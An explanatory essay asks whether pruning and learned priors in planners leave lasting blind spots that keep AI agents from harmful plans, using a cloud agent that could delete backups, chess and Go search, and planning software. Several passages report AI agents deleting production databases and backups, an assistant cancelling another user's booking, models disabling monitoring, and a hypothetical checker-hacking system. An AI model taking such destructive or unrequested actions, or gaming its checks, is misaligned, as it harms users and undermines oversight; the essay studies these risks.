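# Can heuristic pruning in planners leave lasting blind spots that keep capable agents safe?

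## Why every planner leaves strategies unexamined, and what that has to do with safety

A planner is a system, or part of one, that generates possible courses of action, predicts their results and picks one. Route finders and chess programs contain planners, and so, in a looser sense, do the language-model agents that companies now give access to their code, email and cloud accounts. Except in toy problems, there are far too many possible courses of action for a planner to examine them all. Rules of thumb, earlier training and time limits determine which ones it examines.

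Planning researchers usually see leaving plans unexamined as a drawback, since the best plan may be among them. It could also make an agent safer. Some plans that would serve an agent's goal would hurt people, and an agent that never finds such a plan will not carry it out on purpose. Researchers disagree about whether harmful plans can reliably stay unexamined, especially as the agent becomes more capable.

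### An agent with a bill to cut

Suppose a company gives a software agent access to its cloud account and tells it to cut the monthly computing bill. The agent can shut down idle machines, compress old logs or buy capacity in advance at a discount. It can also delete the backups with one command. Backups take up a lot of storage and are rarely used, so deleting them lowers the bill immediately and causes no harm until a disk fails months later and the company has nothing to restore from.

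*Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) sets out the standard notation of planning research. A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one in which the goal holds. For example, the action "delete the backups" requires the agent to hold the right credentials. It makes "the storage charge is lower" true and "the company can restore its data" false. If the goal mentions only the storage charge, the second effect does not count against the plan.

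All possible plans form a search tree, with the present state at the root and a branch from each state for every action available there. With 30 options at each of 20 steps, the tree holds 30²⁰ plans, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. A planner that checked a billion plans a second would need about 10¹³ years, several hundred times the age of the universe. Faster hardware barely helps. The same planner could search a tree ten steps deep in a week, and a machine a thousand times faster could search only twelve steps deep in the same time.

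This growth is a problem for any complete search, one that is sure to find a solution if one exists, given enough time and memory. According to *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026), such searches may visit millions or billions of states before they reach a solution. The problem is even worse for the work people most want from advanced AI. *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* argues at length that AI systems able to do large-scale science will be dangerous by default. It describes tasks such as curing cancer as having enormous search spaces in which only a tiny share of action sequences succeed.

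Planners therefore rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for estimating which options are worth examining without working them out in full. In planning software, a heuristic is typically a number, the estimated cost of getting from a given state to the goal. For the cloud account, a heuristic might be "start with the largest charges" or "prefer changes that engineers have made before". Pruning means dropping an option, and everything that would follow from it, without examining it further. If the agent keeps only the three most promising of its 30 options at each step, 3.5 billion plans remain, or one in every 10²⁰, and it can check them all in under four seconds.

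Some pruning is exact, meaning that it provably never discards the best answer. If the agent has already found a way to save $9,000 a month, for example, it can drop a branch where no plan could save more than $2,000. Keeping only the top three options is inexact pruning, which saves work but can discard the best answer, or the only one. The planning program FF uses an inexact rule that keeps only a set of promising "helpful actions" at each state. According to *The FF Planning System* (2011), a search that uses this rule is no longer complete, so it can fail to find a plan when one exists. The difference matters for safety because if deleting the backups is the single best way to cut the bill, exact pruning will never remove that option, and only inexact pruning could hide it.

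Trained systems narrow the search by making some options less likely to be considered, without ruling them out. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, makes rewarded actions more probable. An option's prior is the weight it has before the planner examines it. In tree search, this is the probability that a trained network gives to a move. In Bayesian reasoning, it is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Suppose a network trained on the records of careful engineers gives "delete the backups" a prior of one in a million. A planner that draws ten thousand options at random, in proportion to their priors, has about a 1% chance of drawing the deletion even once.

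A low prior can also stay low because it reduces exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. A learner that never tries the deletion, even in a simulator, never finds out how much money that would save.

### Four reasons why the backups might still be there

Suppose a year passes and the agent has not touched the backups. Four quite different histories fit that fact.

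1. The agent never generated the plan. Deletion was on no list of options that it drew up.
2. The agent generated the plan and pruned it. A heuristic gave the deletion a poor score, and the planner dropped it together with everything that would have followed.
3. The agent examined the plan and misjudged it. It concluded, say, that backup storage was free under the company's contract, so that deletion would save nothing.
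4. The agent understood the plan and rejected it. It saw that deletion would lower the bill and turned it down, perhaps because it gave weight to the company's other interests, perhaps because it expected to be stopped.

A blind spot is a strategy that an agent could carry out and that would serve its goal, but that it doesn't generate, prunes, or consistently underrates. A rejected option is a plan that the agent understands and turns down. If the agent rejects the deletion, the company is protected for as long as the agent's reasons hold, however often it considers the plan. A blind spot protects the company only until the agent finds the plan or corrects its estimate.

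Real software doesn't separate pruning from examining as sharply as the list does. *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (2013) describes expectation pruning, in which the planner evaluates a state but ignores the whole tree below it. An agent using this method could score the state "backups gone" and never look at what the freed money would make possible.

Misjudgment can keep an agent from deleting the backups if it underrates the savings, but it can also lead the agent to delete them if it overlooks the damage. Some planning heuristics overlook damage by design. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* explains that the heuristic in the planner HSP estimates the distance to the goal as if actions never made any fact false. By that estimate, the deletion would look harmless even if the goal included being able to restore data, and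 the planner would discover the loss only when it worked out the step in full.

Real agents have destroyed data through errors of this second sort. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. The same call wiped the backups, and a 30-hour outage followed, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases while trying to overwrite a directory variable, which OpenAI called an honest mistake. Neither account describes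 the data loss as a means to the agent's goal. The agents failed to foresee the consequences of their actions, and that kind of blind spot does not make an agent safer.

An outside observer can't tell from a clean record which of the four histories produced it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, a safety report from September 2026, gives the results of deliberately tricky tests in workplace software. Without an explicit policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. Astra's result could mean that it stopped generating destructive plans, or that it still generates them and rejects them.

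A model's written reasoning partly shows which options it considered. On a set of very hard cybersecurity problems, OpenAI looked for runs in which a model speculated, unprompted, about other agents being present and about contacting them. It found such speculation in 43% of a sample of Sol's runs and in under 4% of Astra's, while Astra arguably attempted contact in 0.2%. If a model writes about contact but doesn't attempt it, it did at least generate the option. The idea's absence from the text is weaker evidence that the model never generated it, because a model need not write down everything that shapes its choice. OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models can.

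### The hope, stated exactly

An agent may be able to carry out a strategy that would serve its goal but harm people. The hope for safety is that the agent never pursues this strategy, because it doesn't generate it, prunes it, or consistently underrates it, but remains good at the rest of its work.

This approach is appealing because it doesn't depend on the agent having good values or on anyone specifying the goal well. The company forgot to mention the backups, but no harm results. However, the approach requires two conditions that ordinary pruning doesn't guarantee.

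For pruning to keep an agent safe, the strategies it leaves unexamined must include the harmful ones. Designers build heuristics to find plans that are valuable and quick to check, and a plan's harm to third parties may not affect either property. Deleting the backups takes one command and saves money immediately, so "start with the largest charges" would lead the agent straight to it. The planner would also have to prune deletion at every step where it is available. If it is one of 30 options at each step, about half of all 20-step plans include it, since 1 − (29/30)²⁰ is roughly 0.49. The agent could also cause the same harm by setting the retention period to zero days or letting the storage contract lapse.

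A harmful plan can be easy to find. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes an Australian case in which a user asked a personal AI assistant to move them up the waitlist for a gym class. The assistant cancelled somebody else's reservation, which the user had not asked for, because it was a short route to the goal.

Priors learned from human behavior give more reason than hand-written heuristics to hope that pruning will keep an agent safe. Competent engineers seldom delete live backups to save money, so a network that imitates them will assign that action a low probability, which indirectly reflects the harm it would do. How far this holds depends on the training data and on how later training changes the policy.

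A low probability of harmful behavior may still be too high for safety. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks in simulation, and Astra received 34 flags for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover different kinds of behavior, including deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring. OpenAI treats the numbers as a guide to its internal risk, and they are not a forecast for other companies. Still, Astra's rate is about one flag per 1,600 tasks, which a busy agent completes quickly, and a single lapse may be enough to destroy backups.

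The blind spot also has to last, which means it must remain when the agent gets more search, more training or more ability to reflect. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* points out that most people in the field want AI that can carry out brilliant, out-of-the-box plans in the real world. Developers therefore work to remove blind spots in general, and a protective one would have to remain while they removed similar ones.

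### What could close the gap

An agent can search more at decision time without further training by using more computation for each choice. This is now an ordinary product setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results at several levels of "reasoning effort", the amount of thinking a model puts into a problem. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel computation at the time of use. OpenAI tested Pro separately in some cases because the setting could materially change the risks, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card*.

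With a prior of one in a million, the cloud agent had a 1% chance of coming up with the deletion in ten thousand draws, but it has a 63% chance in a million draws. More draws make no difference if the prior is exactly zero or a fixed rule always removes the option. *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* illustrates the effect of more search with a thought experiment about chess. A program like AlphaZero, which combines tree search with a trained network, has learned a heuristic that steers it toward keeping its bishops far apart. This constraint conflicts with winning, and enough additional search on the right branches overrides it.

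More or better training changes the heuristic, the prior or the policy itself. The agent might read an engineer's account of how much a firm saved by clearing out old backups, or try the deletion in a simulator and receive a reward for the smaller bill. Training can also correct a misjudgment that had been preventing harm. The same essay describes a hypothetical puzzle-solving system that gets low reward whenever it hacks the program that checks its solutions. The designers hope it learns not to cheat, but it may instead come to believe, falsely, that hacking fails, and it may start hacking once it learns otherwise.

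Training can also make harmful actions less likely. OpenAI relied on extra cautious prompting to stop earlier models from overwriting users' data, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without that prompting. A test that counts overwrites cannot show whether such training keeps a model from considering the option or disposes the model to reject it.

Reflection is the agent's examination of its own thinking. The cloud agent might go through the bill line by line, notice that in a year it has never proposed anything for the line marked "backup storage", and ask why. Noticing this pattern in its own omissions redirects its search, even though it has not drawn a million more options or learned a new fact about storage. In the essay's human parallel, people seldom endorse a fear of heights as one of their values, and they look for ways to overcome it when it seriously obstructs what they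 want.

Researchers disagree most about the effects of reflection. Some expect a general problem solver to get around any block on its thinking, while others think an agent that can reflect may have its own reasons to keep its search narrow.

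## Pruning rules in planning software and chess programs

Programmers have pruned search trees in chess programs since the 1950s and in planning software for decades. This has left a long record of what pruning rules lose and how people recovered it, though some rules lose nothing.

### Alpha-beta pruning

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on down to some depth. It scores each position at the bottom, with higher scores for positions that are better for White. Then it works back up the tree, assuming that White picks the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest.

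Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 3, 5 and 6 to White. Black would choose the 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leads to a position worth 1, so B is worth at most 1. That is less than A, so the program can drop B without examining the other two replies. If the first two replies to C lead to positions worth 8 and 2, the program drops C after the second. It has examined six of the nine positions, and no score in the other three could have changed the choice of A.

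Alpha-beta pruning is the general form of this reasoning. The program keeps two bounds. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. The program drops any branch that falls outside these bounds, because one of the players has a better option elsewhere and would avoid it.

How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If the 2 had come first among the replies to C, the program would have needed to examine only five positions. With b moves at every turn and an even depth d, the full tree has b^d positions at the bottom. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta examines only 2b^(d/2) − 1 of them. With 30 moves and a depth of eight, it examines 1,619,999 positions instead of about 6.6 × 10¹¹. At a million positions a second, the search takes under two seconds instead of more than a week.

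A poor move-ordering heuristic makes alpha-beta slower but doesn't change its answer, so exact pruning of this kind creates no blind spot. But the guarantee covers only the tree the program builds and the scores it assigns. If the scores at the bottom of the tree are wrong, alpha-beta returns the same wrong answer as a full search would.

### Rules that can lose the best move

In 1950 Claude Shannon described two types of chess program. Type A examines every move to the same depth, while Type B examines only moves that look plausible and follows them further. Most programs were Type B, or selective, until the mid-1970s (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008, *Verified Null-Move Pruning*). They used their programmers' chess knowledge to pick a few plausible moves in each position. If a strong move didn't look plausible, the program ignored it however much computing time it had. Once Type A programs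 could look five plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player), they often beat the selective ones, and most programmers gave up this kind of pruning.

Selective search came back in the early 1990s with null-move pruning, which assumes that some move is always better than doing nothing. Before the program examines Black's moves in a position, it lets Black pass and searches White's replies to a reduced depth, typically two or three plies less than usual. If Black still stands so well that White would have avoided the position, the program drops the position without examining any of Black's real moves. When David-Tabibi and Netanyahu wrote, programs with such pruning had won every World Computer Chess Championship since 1992.

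The assumption is false in zugzwang, where having to move is a disadvantage. For example, an endgame with a white king on d6, a white pawn on e6 and a black king on d8 is a draw if it is White's turn. If it is Black's turn, the black king has to step aside and the pawn becomes a queen. A program that lets Black pass finds a draw. If a draw is enough for the program to prune the position, it never examines Black's two legal moves, both of which lose. Searching more deeply after the pass doesn't correct the mistake, because Black would draw if passing were legal. The mistake becomes apparent only when the position arises on the board and Black is already lost.

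Many programs avoid the problem by switching off null-move pruning in endgames with few pieces. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu added a check. When passing looks good enough, their program still searches the real moves, one ply less deeply than usual. If none of them justifies the cut, the position is a zugzwang and the program searches it again at full depth. On 434 positions with a forced mate in four moves, standard null-move pruning with a three-ply reduction found the mate in 379, and the checked version found it in 431. On a separate set of 869 positions, the check roughly doubled the work at the greatest depth they tried. They left out positions where one side had only a king and pawns, where zugzwang is common, so the gain came mostly from catching threats that the shallow search had missed.

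Some programmers leave the check out. A contributor to the forum thread *What is verification search & what is it for ?* writes that the check helps with chess problems but adds little playing strength, because zugzwang is relatively rare. In another thread, *Null-moves and zugzwang*, a programmer reports that no setting of the check had so far done better than plain null-move pruning, although the check would solve some zugzwang positions that the program was getting wrong. Programmers can therefore knowingly leave a gap they could close, because closing it does little to help the program win games.

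Late move reductions are milder because they delay the full search of a move rather than removing it for good. The program sorts the moves by how promising they look, then searches the first few to full depth and the later ones less deeply. If a late move still scores above alpha, the program searches it again at full depth, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions*. The rule can miss a sacrifice whose benefit shows only after the shortened search has stopped. More search time fixes this. If the benefit appears after 12 plies and the rule takes off four, a 16-ply search will reach it.

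Even without pruning, a program that stops at a fixed depth misses anything that happens one ply later. The chess programmer Hans Berliner called this the horizon effect. A program that is bound to lose its queen may give away one pawn after another with check, because each delay pushes the loss of the queen past the last ply it examines. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes a position of this kind in a set of hard chess puzzles. White can force mate, but Black has many delaying moves, and most programs struggle with them, while a person can see that they won't help. A deeper search uncovers any particular loss, but it has a horizon too. Programmers therefore extend the search along checks and captures until the position is calm enough to score.

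### Fortresses

Deeper search helps a program much less in a fortress, a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely because the stronger side cannot break through. The Spectator gives an example from a 1970 junior tournament, in which Laszlo Hazai offered his queen for a knight. His opponent, Arshak Petrosian, took the queen but then had no way to get his pieces through, and the game was drawn.

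A chess program has trouble here because the weaker side looks lost at every search depth. After ten or forty plies of kings moving back and forth, the stronger side still has its extra rook, and the program still scores the position as winning. Only the count for the fifty-move rule changes. This rule allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. *generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a drawn position that Stockfish, the leading chess program, scored as winning until its search could reach a draw under this rule.

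In one tournament game, Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program, escaped from a lost position by building a fortress against Stockfish. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that Stockfish still rated its own position 7 points ahead after searching 11 billion positions. Its score stayed above 3 for over 100 moves, and a score of 3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning.

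In May 2025 Blass, in *a bug in stockfish?*, posted a fortress, a position where Black has an extra rook but locked pawns keep it out. Stockfish searched more than three billion positions in six minutes, scored Black about two points ahead, and then reported nothing for over 40 minutes. Another forum member had Stockfish play the position as Black against Leela. Its score first reached zero on move 44, six moves before the fifty-move rule would apply. Another program, Crystal 8, scored the position as a draw within seconds, but its successor, Crystal 9, did not recognize the fortress.

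The error lies in the scoring, so better scoring can remove it. A forum member answering Flohr, in *Does bounded rationality allow draw-traps against perfect-play-seeking agents?*, argues that no position is inherently misjudged, since programmers can always change the evaluation to get it right. Stockfish's developers later announced that version 18 judges fortresses "significantly better" than earlier versions, partly because the program now adjusts its scores according to patterns it finds during the search, but they gave no failure rate. The fortress blind spot persisted despite enormous amounts of search, then shrank when people worked on the evaluation.

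### Helpful actions in FF

Planning software usually has no opponent, but it uses inexact rules too, such as the helpful-action rule in FF, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel built. Like HSP, FF estimates its distance from the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions never make facts false. It then uses that solution to identify "helpful" actions, which are those the planner can take now that bring about a fact the solution needs at its first step. *The FF Planning System* gives the example of a robot that has to carry two balls to the next room and already holds one in each gripper. It could drive to the next room or drop either ball. Only driving is helpful, so the rule reduces the robot's options from three to one.

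The paper also gives a small abstract problem where the rule removes every solution. In household terms, a heater is running from the only wall socket, and the goal is to have both the heater and a lamp on. The planner can unplug the heater and plug in the lamp, or fetch a battery and run the lamp from that. In the easier version, nothing ever goes off, so plugging the lamp into the wall solves the problem in one step, and fetching the battery doesn't count as helpful. If FF takes only helpful actions, it can swap the plugs forever but will never fetch the battery.

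FF detects the failure when its search runs out of new states. It then discards its work and starts again with a complete search that does no pruning. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011), which describes a later version that also handles numbers, calls this arrangement a "safetynet". The complete search will find the battery in a problem this small. However, *How FF Works* warns that complete search is too inefficient for larger problems, so in practice FF may never find a solution that pruning removed from a large problem.

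To avoid pruning away the solution, Hoffmann and Nebel also devised a version of the helpful-action rule that provably keeps the first step of every optimal plan. On all their test problems of the basic kind, it counted every available action as helpful, so it pruned nothing. They also tried restarting the failed search with random variation, but the new attempts ran into the same problems. The paper proves that checking in advance whether a problem contains states from which the goal can't be reached is about as hard as planning itself.

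The rule did little harm in their tests, where FF's first search failed on the same problems with helpful-action pruning as without it. The lamp and heater example shows that the rule can hide every solution, but not that it often does.

### Pruning that widens after a failure

Other planners loosen their pruning in steps. Beam search keeps only a fixed number of the best-scoring states at each depth, say a thousand. If the path to the goal runs through the state ranked 1,001st, the search misses it. A programmer can rerun the search with two thousand states, then four thousand, until it drops no states or runs out of memory.

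Iterated width, which Nir Lipovetzky and Héctor Geffner introduced in 2012, prunes states based on their novelty instead of how promising they look. At width 1, the planner keeps a new state only if it makes some fact true for the first time in the search. A problem with 100 facts has 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable states, but at most 100 can pass this test after the starting state. At width 2, the planner also keeps a state if some pair of facts is true together for the first time, which raises the limit to 5,050.

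In the lamp and heater example, the planner has already reached states where the heater is on, where the lamp is on, and where it has the battery. The state with both appliances on contains no new single fact, so at width 1 a planner that applies the novelty test before checking for the goal discards the solution. At width 2 it keeps the state, because "lamp on" and "heater on" have not appeared together before. The procedure starts at width 1 and increases the width whenever the search fails. If the width reaches the number of facts, the planner discards only states it has seen before and can no longer lose a solution.

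Tom Silver and colleagues applied the same idea to a learned rule in 2021. They trained a neural network to predict which objects matter in a planning problem. The planner first uses only the objects that the network scores above a threshold. If it finds no valid plan, it lowers the threshold and adds more objects, until it has included them all. A mistake by the network slows the planner but doesn't permanently hide a solution.

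A less drastic alternative is to rank options without discarding any. *Variants of Enforced Hill Climbing* (Kaynar, 2026) compares the two approaches in Fast Downward, a planning system that many researchers use. The planner can drop every action that its heuristic doesn't favor, or it can keep all the actions and put the favored ones at the front of the queue. Ranking only delays an unpromising action, much as a low prior delays a move in the tree searches of programs like AlphaZero.

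### Planners that report no solution when there is one

All these repairs depend on the planner detecting that it has failed, and software sometimes gets this wrong. In January 2026, the user dawson-tomasz showed in *EHC can fail to find a solution on undirected state spaces* that Fast Downward's version of FF's first search fails on a small toy-block puzzle in which every move can be undone. The cause was a work-saving rule that stops the planner from returning to any state it has already visited.

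Kaynar shows how this goes wrong on a map of six states. The planner moves to a state that looks closer to the goal, then to a neighboring state that looks closer still. Every route from there to the goal leads back through the state it just left, which it may not enter again. If the planner clears its list of visited states each time it makes progress, it finds a five-step plan. Yet Fast Downward solved 1,279 standard test problems when it kept the list permanently and 1,037 when it cleared the list, because repeated visits used up its time. The developers decided to rename the search and document the behavior for the time being, rather than change it.

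On the blocks puzzle, Fast Downward at least reported that it had stopped without finding a solution. A false report that none exists is worse, because anyone who believes it has no reason to look further. The developer simon (2026) described such a case in February in *Unwanted unsafe pruning*. Some heuristics can return an infinite distance, meaning that the goal is unreachable, even when it can be reached. If every heuristic in use makes this mistake about the starting state, the planner discards that state and reports that it has completely explored the problem and that there is no solution. This happened even though the user had turned off the setting that allows such pruning.

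In *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness*, a discussion opened by gabi (2026), Fast Downward's developers added checks on whether a given combination of search method, heuristic and pruning is sure to find a solution if one exists. The aim is for the planner to report "no solution exists" only when the combination has that guarantee, and otherwise to report that it found none. Older faults can last for years. In *Lama first configuration unable to find a solution*, Nishanth (2023) asked why the planner was failing on a household task. A developer confirmed that LAMA, a popular setup of Fast Downward, was known to report some solvable problems as unsolvable. Fast Downward's *List of issues* still had an entry about wrongly reported dead ends in May 2026.

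False reports of this kind matter for safety because people can use planners to look for harmful plans. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes giving a planner a goal state that should never occur. If the planner finds a plan, the system has a flaw, and the designers change the available actions or other parts of the task until no such plan exists. For the cloud account, they could take away the agent's permission to delete backups. This protection doesn't depend on gaps in the agent's search, since even a complete search would find no way to delete the backups. But the designers need a complete search to confirm that the flaw is gone, because a planner that wrongly reports "no solution" would lead them to trust a repair that doesn't work.

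### When the search widens

Suppose the cloud agent from the previous section uses learned pruning like Silver's, and its network rates the backups as unimportant. The company asks it to save $5,000 a month. Removing idle machines and old logs saves $6,000, so the planner succeeds without considering the backups. The company then raises the target to $9,000. The planner can't reach it with the objects it has, so its fallback lowers the importance threshold and adds the backups, which makes the harmful option available just when the harmless ones have run out.

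If the company asks the agent to save as much as it can, without setting a target, any saving counts as a success and nothing triggers the wider search. Similarly, Stockfish's own scores did not show that it was failing to break a fortress. Evidence of failure then has to come from outside, for example when a competitor's agent saves more and the developers look for the reason. Programs that examined every move exposed the weaknesses of selective chess programs in this way in the 1970s.

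Developers tolerate a blind spot when fixing it wouldn't improve anything they measure, as some chess programmers do with zugzwang. They are more likely to notice a blind spot that hides the backups, because the missed saving would show up in the bill.

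## Learned priors in Monte Carlo tree search

A typical Go position has a couple of hundred legal moves, and for decades nobody could write a rule that reliably scored an unfinished game, so the search methods that worked in chess worked badly in Go. In 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one using a search that drops no legal move outright. A trained network gives every move a prior, and the search spends most of its time on moves with high priors. The longer the search takes to reach a move with a low prior, the better that prior hides the move.

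### How the search chooses what to examine

Google DeepMind says its AlphaGo program uses two neural networks, a policy network that proposes the next move and a value network that predicts the winner. AlphaGo learned from thousands of expert games and then from games against versions of itself. Its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, started from random play and used no human games.

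Monte Carlo tree search combines the two kinds of prediction. It repeats four steps, and one round of them is called a simulation.

1. Selection: starting from the position on the board, the program moves down the tree it has built so far. At each position it follows the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree and stores the prior of each legal move there.
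3. Evaluation: the value network estimates who will win from the new position. The 2016 AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a quick game played out to the end.
4. Backup: the program goes back up the path, adds one to the visit count of every move on it, and updates the average value of each.

The score in the first step is

value estimate + c × prior × √N / (1 + n)

where N counts visits to the position, n counts visits to the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The value estimate favors moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. When the simulations are over, the program plays the move with the most visits.

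### How long a neglected move waits

Suppose the program's favorite move has an estimated value of 0.6, while a neglected move starts at 0.5. Almost all visits go to the favorite, so its n is close to N and its bonus is close to zero. The neglected move has n = 0, so its bonus is c × prior × √N, which grows with every simulation the program spends elsewhere. The program first visits the neglected move when this bonus exceeds the gap in value:

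c × prior × √N > gap, or N > (gap / (c × prior))²

With c = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the wait is about a million visits for a prior of 1 in 10,000 and about a hundred million for a prior of 1 in 100,000. The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the prior.

One visit often fails to reveal a good move, since its benefit may appear only several moves later. After a disappointing first visit, n rises to 1 and the bonus halves, so N has to quadruple before the program tries the move again. If the estimate stays low, the tenth visit happens only when N is a hundred times what it was at the first.

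| Prior of the neglected move | Visits to the position before the first try | Before the tenth try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 10 billion |

The wait also depends on how good the alternatives look. If the favorite turns out to be worse than expected and the gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the first try comes a hundred times sooner. The cloud agent's backups would therefore be least protected once the agent had run out of harmless savings, as with the planners that widen their search after a failure.

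### Moves 37 and 78

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's move 37 broke several usual rules of good play, and commentators at first thought it was a mistake. *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, an annotated account of the move, puts its probability under the policy network at about 1 in 10,000. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low prior.

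DeepMind set c to 5 in the 2016 program. With a gap of 0.1, under the formula, a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 then gets its first visit after about 40,000 visits to the position. AlphaGo could search tens of thousands of positions a second. The real gap is unknown, but even one several times larger would have delayed the first visit by only seconds or minutes.

The 1 in 10,000 figure was the predicted probability that a human expert would play the move. The cloud agent's low prior on deletion is likewise a prediction of what a careful engineer would do. In game two, the search chose the move despite its low probability because it scored better.

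Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, a wedge in the center of the board, also had a reported probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo lost that game. Its search was less likely to find move 78 in advance than it was to find move 37. Every simulation starts from the current position on the board, where move 37 was an option. Move 78 was a possible reply to AlphaGo's own move 77, so only the simulations that went through that move 77 counted toward its N. If a tenth of them did, the search needed ten times as many simulations to try move 78.

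The low prior explains only part of the defeat, because AlphaGo no longer had to find move 78 once Lee had played it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, wrote during the game that the mistake came at move 79. The value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning then, and the figure fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo was misjudging a position it was searching directly. Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, said that June that the team had fixed the weakness and the program now answered move 78 correctly.

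### Plans with several unlikely steps

A plan that needs two unlikely steps is much harder to find with this selection rule than a plan that needs one. Suppose both steps have a prior of 1 in 10,000 and neither looks promising until the program has tried both. The program tries the second step only after a million visits to the position that the first step leads to. With c = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the first step receives its millionth visit only after about 10¹⁸ visits to the starting position.

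Other searches do far better with the same priors. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced Levin tree search for puzzles where the aim is to find any solution at all. It multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each path, and always examines next the path with the lowest ratio of depth to probability. They proved that the number of positions it examines before reaching a solution is at most

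depth of the solution / probability of the solution

For the two unlikely steps this comes to 2 / 10⁻⁸, or 200 million, instead of 10¹⁸.

*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) compares probability to a liter of water that enters the tree at the root and divides at every branch. The ends of all the paths together never hold more than a liter, however the water divides. If C is the solution's ratio of depth to probability, every path the search examines before the solution has a ratio of at most C, so its length is at most C times its share of the water. The lengths of these paths therefore add up to at most C. The paper also proves a lower bound of similar form, so the search generally can't find an improbable solution much faster than this.

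The ratio has to include depth. Orseau and colleagues describe a tree in which the left branch, with probability ½, leads into an endless corridor with no further choices, so every position along it keeps the probability ½. The right branch splits in two repeatedly, so positions two steps down have a probability of at most ¼. A search that always takes the most probable position next follows the corridor forever and never finds a solution on the right, even one with a probability of ¼. A search that takes the position with the lowest ratio of depth to probability eventually leaves the corridor, because the ratio rises with each step along it.

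For a ten-step plan, the bound is about 10¹¹ positions if each step has probability 0.1, and about 10,000 if each has probability 0.5. Matching this improvement through hardware would require a machine about ten million times faster. Training that makes each step moderately more likely can therefore remove a blind spot much faster than adding computing power does.

Developers can also raise the bound through training. Lowering the probability of just one of the ten steps from 0.5 to one in a million raises it from about 10,000 to about 5 billion. But this can protect the backups only if every version of the plan needs that step, and the cloud agent has several ways to get rid of them. Orseau and colleagues also analyze a search that draws whole plans at random from the policy. Its expected running time depends on the combined probability of all the solutions, so finding any one of a thousand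 variants with a probability of one in a billion each is as easy as finding a single plan with a probability of one in a million.

Recognizing a useful halfway point also reduces the work. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) starts further searches from positions inside the tree and divides the effort among them. If the search identifies the position after the fifth of ten steps as a good place to restart, it has two five-step problems to solve. With a probability of 0.1 per step, each has a bound of 500,000, for a total of about a million, compared with 10¹¹ for the full ten-step search. The saving depends on restarting from the right position, and effort on searches from the wrong ones is wasted.

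### When every step looks like a mistake

Tree search can also keep missing a plan that the priors don't disfavor. For example, suppose a corridor has 20 exits. The reward is 0.95 for leaving by the first exit, 0.90 for the second, and so on down to 0 for the twentieth, but walking past all of them earns 1. Until the last step, moving forward appears only to lower the reward.

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) used this problem to show that the worst-case losses of UCT, a widely used form of Monte Carlo tree search without learned priors, grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the corridor gets longer. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected the proofs and extended the analysis to the selection rule of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. With 20 exits and equal priors for leaving and walking on, that rule needs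 more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations to first reach the end. Examining every position in a complete tree of that depth takes about two million steps, and Levin tree search needs at most about 22 million.

The cause is the same squaring that made two unlikely steps require so much search, repeated from one exit to the next. The result holds only if the program estimates a move's value by averaging the rewards it has seen and keeps returning to exits with known rewards. Orseau and Munos note that the bound doesn't apply to a search that visits each exit only once. A value network that had learned to predict a high reward at the end would also remove the obstacle.

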